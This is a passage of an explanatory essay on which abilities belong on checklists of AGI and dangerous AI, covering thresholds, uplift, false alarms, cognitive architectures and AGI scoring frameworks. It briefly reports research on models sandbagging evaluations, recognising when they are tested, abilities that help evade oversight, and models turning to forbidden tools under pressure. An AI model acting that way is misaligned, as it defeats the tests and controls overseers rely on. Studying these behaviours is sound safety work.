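# Which capabilities belong on a checklist of dangerous general intelligence

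## What a capability checklist is for

A capability checklist is a list of abilities that researchers, AI companies and governments use to judge how advanced an AI system is. Some people write these lists to determine when a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Others write them to determine when a system has become dangerous enough to need new precautions.

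In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) put GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, at 57% of general intelligence. By then, OpenAI had been applying its safeguards against biological weapons to the reasoning version of the model for two months, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system can be little more than halfway to general intelligence and already call for precautions against mass casualties, because the two judgements come from lists with different purposes.

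### Definition and warning

A capability checklist can define a kind of mind or warn of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote theirs to define AGI, which they describe as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list therefore includes an ability if well-educated adults have it. They define dangerous systems separately. A "Pandemic AI" can engineer a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and a "Cyberwarfare AI" can run sophisticated campaigns against power grids or financial systems. They note that either could arrive before or after AGI.

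The checklist in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is meant to give warning of harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the nine abilities on it are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and some would help an AI evade human oversight.

An entry can be right for one of these purposes and useless for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues count keeping a musical beat towards their score, as part of auditory processing, though it is hard to think of a catastrophe that depends on it. Few well-educated adults can find an unknown flaw in server software, so that skill has no place in a definition of human-level ability, but it belongs near the top of any list meant to warn of cyberattacks. Any definition of a general mind must include reading, but every current model can read,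 so reading cannot separate the dangerous models from the rest. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generically useful skills such as understanding text and browsing the internet, even though these may matter to the harms they describe.

Some capabilities, such as planning, appear on both kinds of list but with a different bar. Hendrycks and colleagues mean devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal, at the level of an educated adult. Shevlane and colleagues mean making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them to obstacles or adversaries. A definition may also omit a capability that a warning list should include. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the human-ability definition excludes autonomous agency, the capacity to act without step-by-step direction.

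### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary has a plain counterpart in a household with a small child.

A *capability* is something a system can do when someone has set it up to do its best, whether or not it normally does it. A child who has once climbed onto the kitchen counter has that capability, even on days when she doesn't climb.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures it in AI models by giving each model a task and two tools that could both complete it. The researchers warned the model against one tool, made the other return errors, and then applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on their measure of how readily a model turns to the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave that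 tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings. A model's general capability was a poor predictor of how it behaved, so a list of capabilities cannot replace a test of propensity.

An *affordance* is the access, tools or permissions that a system has in a given setting. For the child, it is the chair that someone left beside the counter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives internet access, running code and prompting other AI systems as examples. Affordances are easier to change than capabilities or propensities, since a developer can withdraw internet access without retraining anything. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists all three as things to consider when looking for risks, but a capability checklist covers only capabilities.

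A *threat model* describes a path from an AI's ability to a specific harm, naming the actor and the steps. It is like tracing how a child could push a chair to the counter, climb up, open the cupboard and reach the drain cleaner. The actor may be a person who misuses the AI, or the AI itself. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow a human attacker through five stages, from the idea to the release. Sehwag and colleagues treat the AI as the actor and assume it has no malice, only a task it could finish sooner by using a forbidden tool.

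A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law calls for new precautions, much as parents fit a stair gate when a child can crawl rather than after a fall. Developers set their thresholds in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that also sets out the response to each one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a *risk threshold*, by contrast, as a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Developers prefer capability thresholds largely because a model's abilities are easier to observe than the probability that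 it will cause harm.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measured uplift therefore depends on the baseline. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, compares people who have the AI with a baseline such as people who have only the internet. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. If the baseline instead moved forward every year to include the previous year's models, each new model might add only a little, and a large total increase could build up without any single study detecting it.

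*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a request, with the best supporting software it has. In the hacking exercises for GPT-5, it supplied a computer with the usual attack tools already installed and scored each exercise on twelve tries. It still described the results as probable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them. A further difficulty is that a model may perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

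### Three senses of "predicts risk"

People usually defend an entry on a warning list by saying that it predicts risk. This can mean three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

An ability may be on the checklist because the harm cannot happen without it. Google defines its critical capability levels this way. It traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines each level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to do so. The evidence that an ability is necessary comes from working through the path step by step. But the model may not need to have every such ability itself. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a user can sometimes supply a missing one, or hire other people or use other AI systems to supply it.

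An ability may be on the checklist because it rises together with dangerous abilities, whether or not it contributes to the harm. The evidence for this is statistical and comes from scores across many models. OpenAI relies on this kind of correlation when it uses automated tests as proxies for a threshold, and it tracks a category of risk only if it can find tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Such a proxy works only while the two abilities keep rising together, so a developer who trained one without the other would make the proxy unreliable.

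Or they may mean that the ability appears early enough for someone to act. This is a claim about timing, so the evidence has to come from successive models. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level between assessments. OpenAI gives a leading and a lagging indicator for its Critical threshold on AI that improves itself. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Anyone who waited for the lagging indicator would learn of the acceleration months after it began.

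A sign of danger can be necessary for the harm, correlated with it or early enough to give warning, without being all three. In the kitchen example, suppose the worry is still the drain cleaner. A grip is necessary because the child cannot open the cupboard without one, but babies can grip from birth, so a firm grip gives no warning. Her shoe size is correlated with her reach but has nothing to do with how she gets into the cupboard. Crawling is an early sign that usually comes months before climbing and leaves time to fit a lock, but it isn't necessary, since some children learn to climb without ever crawling.

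The ability to break into computer networks has a similar range of possible indicators. A model needs to understand text to do it, but every current model does. Its scores on general tests may rise with its hacking skill. Success with help might be an early sign that it will later succeed alone. When OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on five simulated network attacks, the model completed none of them unaided, but occasionally completed two when the testers gave it a rough plan. A single model's results cannot show whether success with hints reliably comes before success without them, or by how long.

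### False alarms and misses

A warning list can flag a harmless system, which is a false alarm, or pass a dangerous one, which is a miss. Any entry trades one kind of error against the other. The invented numbers below show how.

Suppose 4 of 20 models are dangerous, and the checklist has room for only one of two entries. The examination entry flags every model that scores above a set mark in a general science examination. The attack entry flags every model that completes a simulated cyberattack without help.

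| Invented example | Examination entry | Attack entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged (of 4) | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless models flagged (of 16): false alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Dangerous models passed: misses | 0 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | 4 of 10, or 40% | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Share of dangerous models caught (recall) | 100% | 75% |

Choosing between the two entries requires weighing their errors as well as counting correct verdicts. The examination entry is right about 14 models and the attack entry about 18, but an empty list, which never raises an alarm, is right about 16 and misses all four dangerous models. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The total harm is then 6*F* for the examination entry and *F* + *M* for the attack entry, so the examination entry is better when *M* is more than five times *F*. That condition is easily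 met if a false alarm means some weeks of extra testing and a miss means an epidemic. It is much less obviously met if a false alarm would halt a company's work for a year.

The mix of models also matters. If the error rates stay the same but there are 200 models, still only 4 of them dangerous, the examination entry produces about 74 false alarms and 4 correct ones. The test hasn't changed, but about 95% of its alarms are now false, and developers may well stop heeding it.

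OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. Few tests offer both, partly because an ability can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient for it. A model that lacks a necessary ability cannot cause the harm, so testing for that ability produces no misses as long as the elicitation was good and nobody else supplies the ability. The test may still produce many false alarms, because a model can have one necessary ability and lack the others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has. Where OpenAI could not rule this out, it has treated the model as having reached the threshold without direct evidence, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a miss. It did this with GPT-5 in biology.

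Inadequate testing can also cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability, even when the checklist entry for it is sound. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically by comparing two testing scenarios with different detection rates. It then assumes that the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a certain level of capability, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. The chance of never noticing that an AI has crossed the danger threshold is about 0.1 in the better scenario and 0.4 in the worse one. These figures come from a worked example, not from real laboratories, but they show that a well-chosen list gives little protection if its tests lag behind the models.

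### Four positions

There are four main positions on what belongs on a checklist. Some researchers list the cognitive faculties that psychologists distinguish in people, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Others, including several large AI companies, start with catastrophic harms and list the abilities each would require. Those most concerned with loss of control list the abilities that would let an AI escape human control, including situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. A fourth group would replace the list with a single measure of general ability, arguing that scores on very different tests tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists call the statistical dimension behind such a pattern a general factor, and they have a corresponding technical definition of general intelligence. *The Rise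 and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored this definition.

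## Lists from research on cognitive architectures

Researchers who tried to build a complete mind had to decide what one consists of, and their lists go back to 1980. Most came from work on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, processes and learning rules that their designers hope will produce all of a mind's behaviour. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building and the agent's knowledge and beliefs to furniture, which the owner can move or replace without changing the building. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, compare it to computer hardware, which stays the same whichever program it runs. In their view, what a person does depends largely on goals, knowledge and the task, but the architecture's effects can be seen in such things as slips of the tongue, memory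 errors and response times.

### How Soar and ACT-R work

Two of the best-known architectures are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which appeared in 1993 but belongs to a family of designs going back to the late 1970s. Researchers have used ACT-R mainly to reproduce human reaction times and errors, and Soar more to build agents that perform tasks, such as simulated fighter pilots for military training. Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, found that the two designs nonetheless have a great deal in common. Both have a working memory for the current situation, a procedural memory of if-then rules and a long-term memory of facts.

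Suppose someone uses ACT-R to model a child adding 7 and 5. The system works in cycles. On each cycle it finds the rules whose conditions match its working memory and calculates a utility for each:

*U* = *PG* − *C*

Here *P* is the probability that the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected time. ACT-R adds random noise and carries out the rule with the highest result. In an invented example, the goal is worth 20. Recalling the answer takes 1 unit of time and works 70% of the time, so its utility is 13. Counting on fingers takes 4 units and works 95% of the time, so its utility is 15, and the model usually counts. Once practice has made recall work 95% of the time too, its utility is 18 and the model usually recalls the answer instead.

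Soar would handle the same sum by proposing, selecting and applying operators, which are possible steps towards a solution. If it lacks the knowledge to choose between operators, it reaches an impasse and creates a new goal of resolving it, perhaps by counting. Soar then stores a new rule linking the situation to the result, so the impasse need not arise again.

For many years Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules. Its developers later added separate memories for facts and for past episodes, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) also mentions reinforcement learning and a spatial visual system. So the list of parts a mind needs has grown even within one project.

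### The Newell Test

Allen Newell, who helped create Soar, thought psychologists were studying parts of the mind separately and had lost sight of how the parts fit together. He published 13 criteria for a theory of the whole mind in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), a paper about how a physical object could have and manipulate symbols, and a slightly different list of 13 in 1990. He gave the 1980 list less than two pages, as though the criteria were obvious.

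In 2003 John Anderson, the psychologist who developed ACT-R, and his colleague Christian Lebiere condensed the criteria to twelve, proposed a way of judging each one, and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections.

| Criterion | Question about the theory | Connectionism | ACT-R |
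|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute almost anything, while still making mistakes? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time operation | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Would its behaviour be useful in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can its agents cope with a changing, unpredictable environment? | Mixed | Better |
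| Knowledge integration | Can it manage everyday inference, metaphor and analogy? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready to take a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Can it explain what conscious phenomena are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the full variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it account for how abilities unfold in childhood? | Better | Worse |
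| Evolution | Does it relate to how human abilities evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Realisation in a brain | Do its parts map fully onto the brain's? | Best | Worse |

Each grade compares a theory's record on one criterion with its record on the others. Every theory receives one Best, four Betters, two Mixeds, four Worses and one Worst, so the grades cannot show which theory is ahead. Anderson and Lebiere chose this scheme to show where each theory needed work, because they did not think it right to grade their own theory against someone else's.

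ACT-R did best on real-time operation because every step in an ACT-R model has a predicted duration. Connectionism did poorly on vast knowledge, partly because new learning in a network can overwrite old learning. It did best on matching the brain, though critics doubted that the brain it assumed was much like a human one. Both theories did worst on evolution, which neither addressed in much depth and which Newell himself had been unsure how to apply as a criterion.

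A test of this kind rewards a theory for addressing each subject. In *Poppering the Newell test*, Taatgen objects that it stresses the areas a theory should cover, when it should weed out false predictions. He would keep Newell's list but use it as the basis of a stricter test that a theory could clearly fail.

Testers must also decide which system they are testing. The developers of Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, claimed that it was the first model to meet most of Newell's criteria. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects the claim and distinguishes Centaur, a fixed system, from the transformer, the type of neural network it is built on. The two could get different results on learning, because a transformer learns a great deal during training, but a finished model with fixed connections does not go on learning in the same way.

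### Achievement and human likeness

Eight of the Newell Test's twelve criteria concern what a system achieves: flexible behaviour, real-time operation, adaptive behaviour, vast knowledge, dynamic behaviour, knowledge integration, language and learning. The other four (development, evolution, realisation in a brain and self-awareness) have more to do with being like a human. A mind assembled in a factory could do everything an adult human does without having grown up or evolved, and possibly without neurons. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) drops development, evolution and the brain when it compares the test with a definition of intelligence that isn't specific to humans.

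Self-awareness is harder to place. Anderson and Lebiere put it among the functions of a mind, but Newell and colleagues admitted they could not say what it does for a mind as a whole. They thought monitoring one's own thinking was clearly important, but found its connection with a full sense of self obscure. They included self-awareness on their list because humans have a sense of self.

Even the criteria about achievement are scored partly on human likeness. Newell and colleagues treat real-time operation as a demand of the environment, which presents threats and opportunities at its own pace, but the Newell Test uses human speed as the standard. ACT-R cannot press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal, and without special memory techniques it cannot retain a long string of digits read out at one a second. Anderson and Lebiere count these limits as successes because people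 have them too. That is right for a theory of human thought, but a machine that reacts ten times faster than a person should not fail a test of what machines can do. Real-time operation may be worth taking from Newell's list, but its pass mark would need to change.

In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, Taatgen and Anderson describe how the field's attention gradually shifted from what architectures can do to how well they model human behaviour in detail.

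### What later lists added and dropped

Sun's *Desiderata for cognitive architectures* (2004) focuses on the human mind. His *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures* defines an architecture as a broad computational model of the mind's essential structure and processes. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) summarises his desiderata as ecological, cognitive and bio-evolutionary realism, adaptation, modularity, routineness and synergistic interaction. That summary does not include language or self-awareness. Sun's additions concern how the parts of a mind divide work and combine, and how much of daily life is routine.

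Langley and colleagues took the opposite course and set aside the matching of psychological experiments to concentrate on intelligent behaviour. They describe nine groups of capabilities:

- recognition and categorisation
- decision making and choice
- perception and situation assessment
- prediction and monitoring
- problem solving and planning
- reasoning and belief maintenance
- execution and action
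- interaction and communication
- remembering, reflection and learning

The list no longer includes development, evolution or the brain, and planning and prediction now have their own entries. Emotion and the effects of having a body appear only as open issues. Speed and scale move to a separate set of measures for comparing architectures, which also includes autonomy and persistence. Persistence is how far an agent keeps pursuing its goals when its surroundings change.

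In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) started instead from eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. For example, the environment is complex and changing, other agents affect the outcome, tasks can be new, and the agent has limited computing resources and a long life. They derived twelve requirements from these characteristics. An agent in such a world needs beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, and it needs to learn as it goes along. It also needs large and varied stores of knowledge, some of it about its own thinking, and the ability to deliberate briefly or at length as the situation allows. Each requirement therefore has a justification beyond the fact that people meet it.

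*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted these requirements with some changes after a workshop in Tennessee in 2009. Laird and Wray had required a fixed structure for all tasks, but the paper allows a system to change its own structure, even drastically, as long as no programmer has to step in for each new task. It also adds 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (physical action), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling of self and others, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Some of the subdivisions are very human, such as smell, altruism and deferred gratification.

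| Entry | Newell Test | Langley and colleagues | Laird and Wray | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Within communication | No separate entry | Within communication |
| Self-knowledge | Self-awareness | Reflection | Knowledge of own thinking | Self-awareness |
| Other agents | No | Communication | Part of the environment | Social interaction |
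| Emotion | No | Open issue | No | Yes |
| Development | Yes | No | No | Used to arrange the tests |
| Evolution and the brain | Yes | No | No | No |

Learning is the only entry here that every list includes in much the same form. Social abilities appear less consistently. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* notes that the Newell Test, whose twelve criteria date from 2003, lacks social abilities and any account of things mattering to the agent. The 1989 version by Newell and colleagues does include living autonomously within a social community.

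The roadmap also proposes tasks that test its competences together, such as learning unfamiliar video games, attending a virtual school and making coffee in a stranger's house. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system that did well on tests of half the areas, in several settings, would represent very substantial progress, and that one that did well on 90% would be close to the goal. They meant this as a rough judgement, and the roadmap gives no formula for a score. Thirteen years later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a percentage score based on ten human abilities.

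Adams and colleagues acknowledge in their roadmap the well-known problem that a system could pass a long list of tasks without being generally intelligent. A developer could write a separate narrow program for each task and a switch that picks the right one. They reply that many of their competences involve learning and generalisation, so even the separate programs would have to learn a good deal. They also prefer broad families of tasks to specific ones, and environments the developers have not seen in advance.

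None of these researchers wrote a list to warn of danger. Newell wanted to know what a theory of the whole human mind must explain, and Anderson and Lebiere wanted to find the gaps in existing theories. Sun wanted better models of human thinking. Langley and colleagues asked what an architecture should support and how to compare architectures, while Laird and Wray asked what a human-level agent must be able to do, given the world it acts in. Adams and colleagues wanted to help research groups with rival methods compare their progress. A sense of smell may well belong on a map of human competence, but nobody in this literature claimed that it is relevant to harm. The lists contain no threat models, which is not a fault given their purposes.

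### The case for listing the whole mind

The best argument for a list this long is that a mind works only as a whole. Newell and colleagues point out that almost any complete task a person performs uses most of the functions that psychologists study separately. Someone who answers a question in conversation has to hear it, interpret it, retrieve something from memory, decide what to say and control the muscles used in speech. A laboratory test isolates one of these functions, and the experimenter handles the rest by choosing the problem, presenting it clearly and announcing when it is over.

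Outside the laboratory the agent has to do all of this itself. The coffee test in the 2012 roadmap, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, shows how much that involves. A robot arrives at an unfamiliar house, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. Adams and colleagues stress that the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. A robot with excellent vision that could not understand speech might miss the right cupboard even when the householder told it where to look.

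Langley and colleagues propose measuring how long an agent lasts in an open-ended environment, such as a simulated planetary expedition, before it fails or stops acting. An agent with no memory of past events might do very well in a geology examination, but on the expedition it could survey the same crater every morning because it wouldn't remember having done so.

The parts can also interfere with one another, which is a reason not to test them only one at a time. Langley and colleagues describe several architectures in which learning more rules made real-time operation worse, because the system had more alternatives to choose from and so became slower. Laird and Wray generalized from such cases, warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already has.

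The argument is persuasive about minds in general, but it gives weaker support to any particular entry on a list. An agent's failure on the expedition shows that something is missing, but not what. To find out, researchers would have to run the same system with and without the suspected part, on the same task and with the same knowledge. Langley and colleagues call for careful comparisons of this kind. They concede that claims about parts working together are hard to test and that even informal evidence for them is rare.

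Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed 84 of an estimated 300 or so cognitive architectures and concluded that there is no comprehensive list of the capabilities that intelligence requires. The existing systems do not settle the question either. Only a few of those surveyed explicitly aimed at general intelligence, and publications often gave too little detail to tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from something its builders had added for one application. Laird and Wray offer their requirements as necessary but not yet sufficient. Adams and colleagues adopted the same requirements two years later but thought they were probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

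It is also hard to infer a system's abilities from its design. Newell and colleagues observe that software can supply almost any intellectual function that the fixed architecture lacks. An agent with no built-in planner can follow a written procedure for making plans, and one with a poor memory can keep notes. Behaviour over a long stretch of open-ended work is therefore better evidence of an agent's abilities than a diagram of the system.

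Langley and colleagues left connectionist systems out of their review because, as far as they knew, none had shown the necessary breadth. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out deep learning, the modern form of connectionism, because in 2016 it was mostly used to solve separate practical problems and offered no unified framework. The broadest AI systems now in use are deep neural networks. Researchers who had judged candidates by whether they contained the expected parts would have overlooked them, although many of the abilities on the researchers' lists are still worth testing.

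## AGI measured against human abilities

Researchers who test what a system does, without looking at how it works inside, still need something to compare it with, and most have chosen people. The basic reason, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also studied human intelligence for over a century and have built up a large stock of tests, many of which isolate a single mental ability.

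Tests of single abilities are useful because a system's strengths can mask its weaknesses. A model that remembers nothing from one day to the next can still appear to know a client's history if somebody pastes the whole file into each conversation. It might do well on a test of the whole job, but it would fail a test of whether it remembers a name from yesterday. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, expect a system with a significant weakness in any major human faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

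However, psychologists developed these tests for people. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is likely to be good at following a complicated argument, but the two abilities may not go together in a language model. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for researchers to check that each test suits computers before relying on it.

### Levels of AGI

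That paper introduced Levels of AGI, a framework from Google DeepMind. Morris and her co-authors examined nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. They want a definition to concern what a system can do, so an AGI need not think like a human or be conscious. It must do many things and do them well. The tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but a body is optional, which rules out the coffee test. The system only has to be capable of the work, because a measure such as the number of jobs replaced would also depend on laws and public acceptance. They prefer tasks that people value in real life to tasks that are easy to score. They also want a series of levels, like those for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

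The resulting grid sets performance against generality.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small jobs through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
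| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall.

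The percentiles are more demanding than they look because, from the Competent level upwards, they compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A person who could match the typical translator, accountant and programmer would be very unusual. A Competent AGI has to match the typical skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is probably beyond any one person. Yet Morris and colleagues think this level best fits many earlier definitions of AGI.

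Measures of generality are much rougher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that they objected to classing systems as either narrow or general, and based their levels on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

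Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They proposed no benchmark because they wanted other organisations and disciplines to help design one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Google would in effect decide whether its own products, and its competitors', had reached AGI.

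Autonomy has a separate scale, because a company can build a very capable system and still use it as a simple tool.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely to work well with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | No AI | None new |
| 1: Tool | The human is in full control and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
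| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the human guides | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

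Autonomy in this sense is largely an affordance, since people decide how much to grant. The third column is a forecast of when each arrangement would work well, but a company can always grant more autonomy than a system's level justifies.

Morris and colleagues also link risks to the performance levels. They expect most risks below Expert AGI to come from what people do with the systems, and existential risks to emerge mainly at the two highest levels. They give no data for this, though OpenAI's early precautions against the misuse of GPT-5 in biology are consistent with it. They add that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter. For example, a system that acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and an overall level does not show such details. Partly for such reasons, they lean towards including dangerous abilities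 such as deception in an AGI benchmark, though they accept that malicious developers could use a public test to train for them.

### Ten domains and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues did specify the tasks, basing their structure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. The theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across many people. If people who recall stories well also tend to recall lists of names well, a psychologist may treat both as signs of a broader memory ability. Decades of such analyses have produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians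 give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

The AGI score turns the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and divides those points among narrower abilities.

| Domain | How the 10 points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters and words 1 | 6 | 10 |
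| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual 4, textual 2, auditory 2, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
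| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten abilities at 1 each, such as reading speed and reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 earned 18 of its 27 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, all of which benefit from large amounts of training text. GPT-5 got 29 out of 30 in the same domains, losing one point for culture. Its largest gain was in reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people know or believe, but half marks for induction and none for adaptation. In a typical adaptation test, the subject sorts cards and has to work out the rule, while the tester says only whether each card is in the right place.

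GPT-4 could not process images or sound at all. GPT-5 can, which accounts for 12 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4: 10 in the visual and auditory domains and 2 for holding images and mixed information in working memory.

Scores did not change in three domains. Both models read, wrote and calculated quickly but scored nothing on the other seven tests of speed. Both produced ideas fluently but got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Neither could reliably retain new information from one occasion to another, and both scored 0% for long-term memory storage. Most people could answer the questions in that domain without effort, such as what someone they met yesterday is called or how a story they read the day before ended.

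In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their published scores do not cover any model from the past year. They designed the tasks so that anyone can grade a system by hand, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

Even a new score would miss some of the progress, because each domain is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but it would also get 10. The cap is reasonable for a definition of human-level ability, but the score cannot distinguish between models above that level.

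### Why the total can mislead

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. They describe a system that gets full marks in nine domains and 0% for long-term memory storage. It would score 90% overall but have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

The trouble comes from adding the domain scores together, which lets points from one domain replace points missing from another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Taking the lowest domain score as the result would fit that comparison better, and would give the system with amnesia 0%. But it would also give GPT-4 and GPT-5 both 0%, which would hide everything that changed between them.

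Users can partly make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long text to work from or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not accept them as substitutes for memory. Long texts take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the method fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. A search tool can retrieve documents, but it doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experience.

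### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

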